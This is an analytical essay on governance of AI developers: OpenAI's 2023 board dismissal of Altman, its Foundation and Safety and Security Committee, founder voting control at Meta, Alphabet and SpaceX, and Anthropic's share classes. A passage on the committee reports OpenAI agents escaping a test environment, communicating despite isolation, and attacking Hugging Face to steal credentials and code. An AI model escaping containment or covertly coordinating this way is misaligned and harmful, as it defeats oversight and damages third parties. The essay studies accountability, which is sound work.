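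Microsoft and the Foundation each own about a quarter of OpenAI, far more than the 2% needed to sue over the balance. The Foundation hardly needs the right to sue, because it can replace the directors. People who own no shares cannot sue to enforce the balance at either company, however much its decisions affect them. The restriction now covers every type of action over the balance, whereas the 2019 text, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only suits on the company's behalf. A suit for failing to monitor a critical risk is a different claim, so the threshold shouldn't apply to it.

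Outsiders may not learn how the directors struck the balance. The company must send shareholders a report on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

With lawsuits this weak, the real pressure on a chief executive has to come from the board.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's board had about as much legal freedom as a board can have. It governed a nonprofit, which has no owners, and the nonprofit controlled the business. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that directors of a nonprofit may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. (Schizer was an expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI.)

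Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board.

On November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's retelling of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Altman responded by asking how he could help. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

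In its public statement, the board accused Altman of not being consistently candid but gave no examples. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, got little more explanation, although his company had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports Nadella's testimony that the firing was "amateur city" and that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor.

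Over the weekend the board lost the support of its own candidate, Murati, who had raised concerns about Altman's management but now began working to bring him back. Altman texted her to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she answered that they were very bad, according to Fortune (2026). The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. They also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Meanwhile, Microsoft offered Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees jobs in a new subsidiary.

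More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks by Murati. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed three days after telling Altman he was fired. The employees also had money at stake in the pending share sale, which would probably not have gone ahead on the same terms if nine-tenths of the staff had left.

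On November 21 the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024.

### What the review and the trial added

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticized the directors for moving quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

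At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026, Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he had put together a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that Altman had resisted their oversight. She said they expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher.

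An example from Murati makes it harder to separate trust from safety. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The directors may not have been trying to stop a dangerous model, but if they couldn't believe what the chief executive said about safety reviews, they couldn't have known whether a model was dangerous.

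Altman denied trying to deceive the board. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticized how it had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Several of the witnesses against him had lost a power struggle with him, and some now ran competing companies, so they had their own reasons to testify against him. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected Musk's claims. But the case was about OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

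### Why the dismissal failed

Money is the most popular explanation. Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI developers' need for capital distorts who has power over them, and that gaps in accountability between boards and managers make this worse. OpenAI could not train its models without Microsoft's money and computers, and its employees had shares to sell. This explains a lot, but not everyone acted in their own financial interest. According to *Highlights musk v altman openai*, Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares when he voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he later supported Altman's return because he didn't want the company destroyed.

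The board's silence is another explanation, and a convincing one. The directors had 52 pages of accusations and published roughly a sentence. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, or worried about being sued. Whatever the reason, employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors most of them didn't, and McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were calling them to say there had been an "evil coup". Still, a fuller statement might not have been enough. Most of the accusations are public now, and Altman is still chief executive. (That isn't a clean test, because by 2026 he had a friendlier board and a review to point to.)

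Murati says OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted to bring Altman back. Toner replied in testimony that Murati had been watching to see which way the wind was blowing without realizing that she was the wind. They may both be right. Suppose every employee would prefer to stay, but would leave if they expected more than half of the others to go. Whether the company holds together then depends on what employees expect each other to do. As interim chief executive, Murati was the person best able to set those expectations, and she signed the letter. Microsoft's offer made signing much safer, because nobody had to risk unemployment.

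On this view, the dismissal could have worked. If Murati had backed the directors on the first day, and they had also had Microsoft's support and a few of the worst examples in writing, many people who signed the letter might have waited to see what happened. The money would also have mattered less, because a sale of shares can still go ahead under a new chief executive if the staff stay.

It is also possible that the employees simply thought Altman was the better leader and had a right to say so. Even then, the board needed to find out how they would react before it acted, and apparently it didn't.

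### What a board needs to use its power

Chief executives at companies other than OpenAI have also proved harder to replace than the law implies. In 2016, after a fatal outbreak, Blue Bell's board took the modest step of voting to stop Paul Kruse from being both chairman and chief executive. Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, and the board reversed its decision in a second vote. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and its finance chief took over immediately. Less than two weeks later the company reinstated Huang, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. The comparison is loose because Huang wasn't dismissed and politics may have played a part.

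Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg as chairman in October 2019 and as chief executive by the end of the year. His successor, David Calhoun, had been a director since 2009 and was already chairman. The reason for the dismissal was also well known, since two 737 MAX planes had crashed and the fleet had been grounded for months. An AI company's board would presumably want to act before a comparable disaster, when a dismissal would be much harder to justify publicly.

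To make that case, the directors need information that doesn't pass through the person they are judging. Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors eventually got evidence from Sutskever and Murati, but both were senior executives who later changed their minds. Regular private meetings with the safety team, or outside assessors who report to the board, would be more dependable. Carter proposes a legal requirement for a second board of technical overseers, modeled on German companies' two boards, which would have to give approval at set points in a model's development. That should improve the directors' information, but it wouldn't have kept OpenAI's staff from leaving, and the 2023 board already had all the authority it needed.

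A successor has to be someone the staff will follow and has to have agreed to the plan, which is awkward to arrange in secret. The more people the directors consult, the more likely the chief executive is to hear about it and start lining up support. The directors can avoid some of the problem by always having an emergency successor in place, as many companies do, so that preparing for a departure doesn't look like a plot. They can also tell the chief executive in advance what would lead to dismissal. Then they can explain a dismissal publicly by pointing to a rule that everyone knew about, without disclosing every complaint they've received in confidence.

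The hardest part of dismissing a chief executive is keeping the staff and the funders, because directors can't order either to stay. In 2023, OpenAI's largest investor offered the company's staff jobs within days of the dismissal. A board could ask a big investor to promise not to hire the company's employees in bulk after a change of leadership, and to keep supplying money and computing power for some months. The best time to ask is while the investor is eager to sign the deal, which may be years before the board has any dispute with its chief executive.

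## OpenAI: a nonprofit foundation above the company

OpenAI has changed its structure since its directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them, much as a majority shareholder could, but it may use that power for different purposes than a shareholder may.

### Control by a charity

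Shareholders can generally vote for whatever makes them richest. A charity has no owners, and its directors owe their fiduciary duty to its stated purpose and to the people it exists to help. If they used their control of a company only to enrich its investors, they would be breaking the law.

The people a charity helps are often too numerous or too hard to identify to enforce that duty themselves, so American states give the job to their attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which makes Delaware's attorney general the legal representative of some eight billion people. This may be the closest company law comes to giving everyone affected a say, although only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect the attorney general.

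### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and capped investors' profits, keeping anything above the cap for itself. It also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can act largely on its own and do most paid work better than people. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all.

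In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. It dropped the plan in May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring on October 28, 2025. The table condenses a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
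| Mission before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

Not For Private Gain considers the result worse than the old structure but much better than the 2024 plan. But the old powers may have been less useful than they seem, since the 2023 board had all of them and still couldn't enforce its most important decision. A narrower power could be more useful if staff and investors accept it.

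### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which nobody else holds. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create new kinds of shares that can elect directors. The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

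The company's directors have to set aside shareholders' returns only on questions of safety and security. This rule clearly covers a decision to release a dangerous model, but it might not cover a military contract or a campaign against a safety law. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets out what the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can approve, so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions the rule covers.

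The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. This may have little legal effect, because the memorandum ties directors to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which did not change. The bigger problem is that the mission is broad enough to justify risky decisions. Taylor (2025) argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company's success increases the value of the Foundation's shares, which pay for its charitable work. A director who agreed, and who thought OpenAI's rivals were more careless, could conclude in good faith that a profitable but somewhat risky release served the mission.

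The attorneys general also had the company adopt OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it would be hard to enforce.

### How the attorneys general can enforce their conditions

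OpenAI signed the agreement with California, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. California could sue OpenAI for breaking one of its conditions. Either attorney general could also use charity law against the Foundation's directors, for example if they allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

Neither attorney general has a veto, however. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission, but it doesn't need permission, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade a judge. The Foundation has to pay for outside experts only to review those changes. If California wanted experts to assess a new model, it would presumably have to pay for them itself, and it would depend heavily on OpenAI's managers to learn that there was anything to assess. Both attorneys general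 are also elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

Neither is publicly known to have sued OpenAI under the agreements. Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the conditions one by one in September and found OpenAI compliant, or presumably compliant, with most of them. It had doubts about three: whether directors put the mission first on safety, whether the company gives the Foundation enough staff and resources, and whether most of the company's directors are independent. It couldn't assess several others because OpenAI publishes so little. To help with this, one condition requires an annual public report on the company's progress toward its mission. The first was due in late October 2026.

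### How a model gets approved

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, gives the first decision to the internal Safety Advisory Group. The group works out how a model could cause severe harm, whether it has crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether to release the model, subject to the SSC.

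The committee could only make recommendations when the board created it in May 2024, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, when the board gave the committee oversight powers. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was saying that the committee had the authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved". Since the restructuring, the Foundation has had to notify California before making any material change to that authority.

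The committee has used its power to delay a model. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay. He said that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. OpenAI hasn't said which models these were or why the committee wanted to wait.

This testimony suggests that the committee routinely reviews important models and doesn't have to wait for someone to raise a concern. The lack of pushback may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were short enough that nobody minded. There is no publicly known case in which Altman wanted to release a model and the committee refused.

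Staff can also stop a release before it gets that far. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had become more persistent at completing tasks, because it was worried about unauthorized behavior. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that researchers raised, not to the SSC. The committee's influence is therefore hard to measure, because staff who expect it to object may hold a model back themselves.

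OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is out of date. The company last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, and had not yet specified safeguards for models with critical capabilities when it decided that Astra might have one. In May 2026 it published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) calls the older policy the "foundation" of its approach, but Not For Private Gain worries that the company will take the narrower one more seriously because breaking it can lead to penalties. The SSC can halt a release even if both documents permit it, but a part-time committee would find it easier to defend an unpopular decision if it could point to a clear standard that the model had failed.

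### Whether the committee hears about problems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks beforehand. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

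The SSC's power to halt a release didn't help, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring, but only if it knew there was a problem. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. It said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

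The committee's members are part-time directors, and nothing public indicates that it has its own staff. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is odd because the Foundation's committee is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety.

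The Foundation could get more help from the company if it wanted. Under the memorandum, the company must supply, free of charge, the people, research and models the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### Whether the Foundation is independent

Any such disagreement would be awkward because the two boards have mostly the same members. By September 2026 the Foundation apparently had eleven directors, nine of whom, including Altman, were also directors of the company. If they had to vote on whether to remove a company director, nearly all of them would be judging themselves or a close colleague. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

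Not all recent appointments have helped. According to the OpenAI Foundation, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both banks are significant customers of OpenAI.

The Foundation also has a great deal of money at stake. By September 2026 its shares were worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost it about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to spend on charitable work in a year. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC toward speed.

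Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, doubts that the Foundation controls the company. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the group argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. When the restructuring went through, its co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Kolter's testimony seven months later is some evidence that it has, but not much, because it covers only two delays of unknown length.

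OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who never attended the company's meetings would know less about what they oversee. Kolter's position is a reasonable compromise. He sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly see.

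In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined him on the same terms, as a director of the Foundation, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer of the company's board. The attorneys general had required a second such director within a year. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit to work on it. He seems unlikely to approve whatever the company wants. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government on AI, and the OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

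Two independent directors out of eleven can't outvote the rest, but they have a better chance on the SSC. When the committee got its oversight powers in 2024, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, who were all on the company's board in 2026. If all three are still on the committee, Kolter and Christiano need only one of them to form a majority. The full board could presumably change the committee's membership, but the chair could not be one of the company's directors.

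### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit business. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the nonprofit as much as $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026), or $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

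OpenAI argued that Musk had given the money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. It also argued that he had missed the three-year deadline to sue. As the Daily Journal explains, Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, twice refused to throw the case out on these grounds, because they depended on disputed facts, which were for the jury to decide.

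On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, although the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026).

The case settled almost nothing about who may enforce a charitable purpose. The jury didn't decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also didn't have to consider Microsoft's role. Donors usually can't enforce a charity's purpose after giving it money unless they attached conditions to the gift. Musk's case did reach trial, so a donor who sues promptly and can prove such conditions might do better. Everyone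 else must still rely mainly on the attorneys general.

The time limit for suing is a problem when an organization changes step by step. OpenAI created its for-profit in 2019, took Microsoft's largest investment in 2023 and restructured in 2025. Someone who sued over the first step would have had little harm to show, but waiting until the change was obvious risked missing the deadline. The attorneys general avoided this problem by bargaining before the last step took effect.

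### What a stock market listing would change

On the day of the restructuring, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for OpenAI, given how much capital it would need. Quartz (2026) reported that Vélez and Vince were appointed as the company moved toward a possible listing. By September 2026, reports suggested the listing would happen in 2027 or sooner.

A listing wouldn't by itself end any of the attorneys general's conditions. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares and the right to appoint every director, and it would have to approve any new kind of share that could elect directors. But California would be entitled to 21 days' notice only if the plan also changed something like the mission or the Foundation's rights, because a listing alone doesn't require notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contract with the company would survive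 a listing.

Selling new shares would slightly weaken the Foundation's protection against other shareholders, who can remove a director with two-thirds of the vote. While the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, removing a director over its opposition would take about 90% of the remaining shares. If a listing reduced its stake to 20%, it would take about 83%. Even with enough votes, the other shareholders couldn't remove more than a third of the board in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

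A listing would also make it much easier for investors to sue over the balance between mission and profit, as it did at Anthropic. A fund that sued over a halted release would probably lose, because directors aren't allowed to consider the fund's returns when they decide on safety. But the directors would still see the share price fall the morning after they halted a model.

Going public could also solve part of the secrecy problem. Companies that sell shares to the public normally have to file their charter and most important contracts, so outsiders could finally read what the SSC has the right to approve.

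## Founders' voting control and Anthropic's trust

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, but a special class of shares lets it choose all the directors. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, founders rather than a foundation hold the special shares. Anthropic divides the power between its founders and a trust, and intricate rules determine which side would win a serious disagreement.

### How a minority owner gets most of the votes

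The usual method is to give the founders shares with ten votes each and sell everyone else shares with one. If a founder owns a fraction f of the company, and each of the founder's shares has k votes, the founder's fraction of all the votes is

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, and his shares have ten votes each, so he holds 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87), or about 60%, of the votes. He would keep his majority until his stake fell to one-eleventh of the company, about 9%. Founders' stakes can fall to that level if they sell shares, give them to charity, or let the company issue a lot of new ones to pay for data centers.

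Companies can get around the limit. In 2014 Google created a class of shares with no votes, which it can use to pay employees and buy other companies without reducing its founders' share of the votes. The New York Times Company lets one class of shares elect about 70% of its directors, and a trust for the Ochs-Sulzberger family holds most of that class, so the family keeps control of the newspaper however small its financial stake becomes. Anthropic's trust has a similar right to elect directors. For its founders, Anthropic used a simpler method and fixed their share of the votes at 50.1%.

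### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

| Company | Who has control | Share of the votes | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% | About 13% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half, together | About 6% in ten-vote shares, plus some nonvoting shares |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% | About 42% |

The figures for Alphabet date from 2025. Musk's figures come from a filing made with American telecoms regulators before SpaceX bought xAI and sold shares to the public, so they will have changed. Only Class B shareholders can remove him, and he owns nearly all of that class, so his hold on his job doesn't depend on these figures.

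Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but kept their votes. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, neither has a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide the outcome if the two disagreed.

Outside shareholders at these companies can still vote, but at Meta a proposal that all of them supported would get only about 40% of the vote. Lawsuits have worked better, mainly when founders tried to change the terms after people had bought shares. Shareholders sued over Google's plan for nonvoting shares, and in 2013 the company agreed to compensate the people who received those shares if the shares traded for much less than voting shares. Google later paid more than $500 million.

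Facebook (now Meta) also proposed nonvoting shares in 2016. Zuckerberg had promised to give away 99% of his shares during his lifetime, and the plan would have let him do that without losing control. Shareholders sued again, and he dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. Anthropic's founders now have roughly the arrangement Zuckerberg gave up on. They adopted it before the public listing, so investors who bought shares in the listing can't complain that the terms changed after they bought.

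Suing Musk may be harder. In January 2024 a man with nine Tesla shares persuaded a Delaware judge to cancel Musk's pay package of about $56 billion, though Delaware's Supreme Court restored it almost two years later. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas within weeks of the first ruling. Texas lets a listed company bar shareholders who own less than 3% of its stock from suing on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $30 billion. Tesla, which also moved to Texas, has adopted the rule.

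Shareholders can also sell, and founders do notice the share price. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had lost most of their value in a year, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging Zuckerberg to cut jobs and spend much less on virtual reality. About two weeks later, Meta announced 11,000 job cuts. But it kept spending heavily on virtual reality, and has lost more than $70 billion on it.

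Mark Zuckerberg didn't take the advice of shareholders who raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. The company resisted them for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. A board with more to fear from its shareholders would have had more reason to act sooner, though nobody can be sure it would have.

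### Google DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had no special shares to protect them after they sold the London AI company to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. They reportedly insisted, as conditions of the sale, that Google would not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee it.

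They then spent years trying to get more than that. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had sought an independent legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. At one point they told staff a separation was coming. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind remained an ordinary subsidiary.

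DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Alphabet owned all of the company's shares and had paid for years of losses, including a debt of about £1.1 billion that it wrote off in 2019. The founders could threaten to leave, and Suleyman did leave, but the company's computers, money and legal rights would have stayed with Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products. In February 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis, who ran the merged group, co-signed the announcement.

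DeepMind's leaders asked for independence after the sale, when Google had nothing to gain by agreeing. Google might have agreed in 2014, when it was still trying to buy the company and Facebook was reportedly interested too. Even an independent DeepMind would have needed someone to pay for its computing, and that funder would have had considerable influence, as Microsoft did at OpenAI.

### Arguments for and against founder control

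Founders want extra votes mainly to protect themselves from impatient investors. A fund that buys shares in an ordinary company can campaign to replace the directors if they turn down easy profits, and it may not care what happens after it sells. Zuckerberg has said he would have been fired more than once without his voting control, for example for refusing to sell Facebook to Yahoo for $1 billion in 2006.

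An AI company that takes safety seriously will sometimes have to turn down profits. Anthropic warns investors, in a passage that Ya Libnan quotes, that its decisions may conflict with their "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". It has limited access to a model that was especially good at hacking, and has chosen not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. Shareholders with enough votes could have pressed it to do otherwise.

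The financial record also looks good for founders with extra votes. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, according to Lichtenberg, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can insist on extra votes when their companies are the most promising, so the votes may not have caused the difference. Three years is also too short to test the main worry, that a founder will keep control after their judgment gets worse.

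The case against founder control is that nobody can remove the founder. Voting control protects the founder's decisions whether or not they are cautious. It lets a founder delay a dangerous model against investors' wishes, but also release one against everybody's advice.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that the less of a company controlling founders own, the less they lose by pursuing a personal project at other shareholders' expense. A founder who owns 13% of a company bears only 13 cents of each dollar that a bad decision costs it.

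That argument is less convincing at a company with a public mission. If the fear is that founders will release a dangerous model to make themselves rich, it is better for them to own less of the company. But a small stake doesn't give them good judgment or help anyone else stop them. Founder control means trusting particular people, which is safer if there is some way to end their control.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

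Anthropic tried to get the protection without giving its founders full voting control. The table gives the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its last amended prospectus before it priced its shares. It also includes details from Lichtenberg and from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | What ends it |
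|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Nothing |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | Fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
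| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Electing and removing most of the directors | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | The holder joins a competitor |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' 50.1% and the trust's four seats are powers over different things. It therefore makes no sense to add them together or ask which is bigger.

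Some decisions need the agreement of both the founders and the trust's directors. Under Delaware law, a company's directors and then its shareholders must normally approve a merger or a change to its charter. The trust's directors are a majority of the board, and the founders have a majority of the general votes, so neither group should be able to sell Anthropic without the other. A buyer who acquired every share on the stock market would still have to persuade both.

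### What the founders own

The first public version of the prospectus listed about 240 million Class A shares for each founder, or 1.68 billion in all. Anthropic had roughly 17 billion shares at the time, counting those it had promised but not yet issued, so the seven founders owned about 10% of the company.

The final prospectus changes this slightly. Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, reports its totals as 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the listing and 18.14 billion once options and other promised shares are included. The founders sold some of their own shares in the listing, 23,648,646 according to Anthropic (2026). The banks that ran the sale then used their right to buy another 147 million new shares, which are not in either total. Allowing for both changes, the founders hold

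- 1.656 / 13.37, or about 12.4%, of the shares that exist
- 1.656 / 18.29, or about 9.1%, of the shares that exist or that Anthropic has promised

The first percentage is the better one to compare with votes, because options carry no votes. The founders' single Class F share therefore gives them about four times as many votes as their ownership would. They can also vote their Class A shares, which make up at least 12.4% of that class, so they have at least 56% of the general votes in total. Rijo reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities can't cancel.

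Amazon, by contrast, was due to hold nonvoting shares equal to 14.6% of the company after the listing, more than all seven founders own, but it can't vote on who sits on the board. Investors don't seem to have minded the terms. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of nonvoting shares.

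The gap between the founders' votes and their ownership will probably grow. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the seven with about 2.5% of the company. A founder can give away 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted. If all seven did that, they would control most general votes while owning a quarter of one percent of Anthropic, a combined stake worth nearly $3 billion at the listing price. Issuing new shares wouldn't reduce their control either, because the 50.1% can't be diluted.

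### How long the founders' control could last

The co-founders direct the Class F share by majority vote, which currently requires four of the seven. This is an important difference from Meta and SpaceX, because Dario Amodei can't decide a shareholder vote alone, or even with his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so Class A shareholders decide the outcome.

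The founders worked together before they started Anthropic and have stayed together since, so a deadlock seems unlikely for now. But as founders leave, fewer are needed for a majority. A founder can stop being a member of the company that holds the Class F share by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If only three remain, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes, and those two could be the Amodeis.

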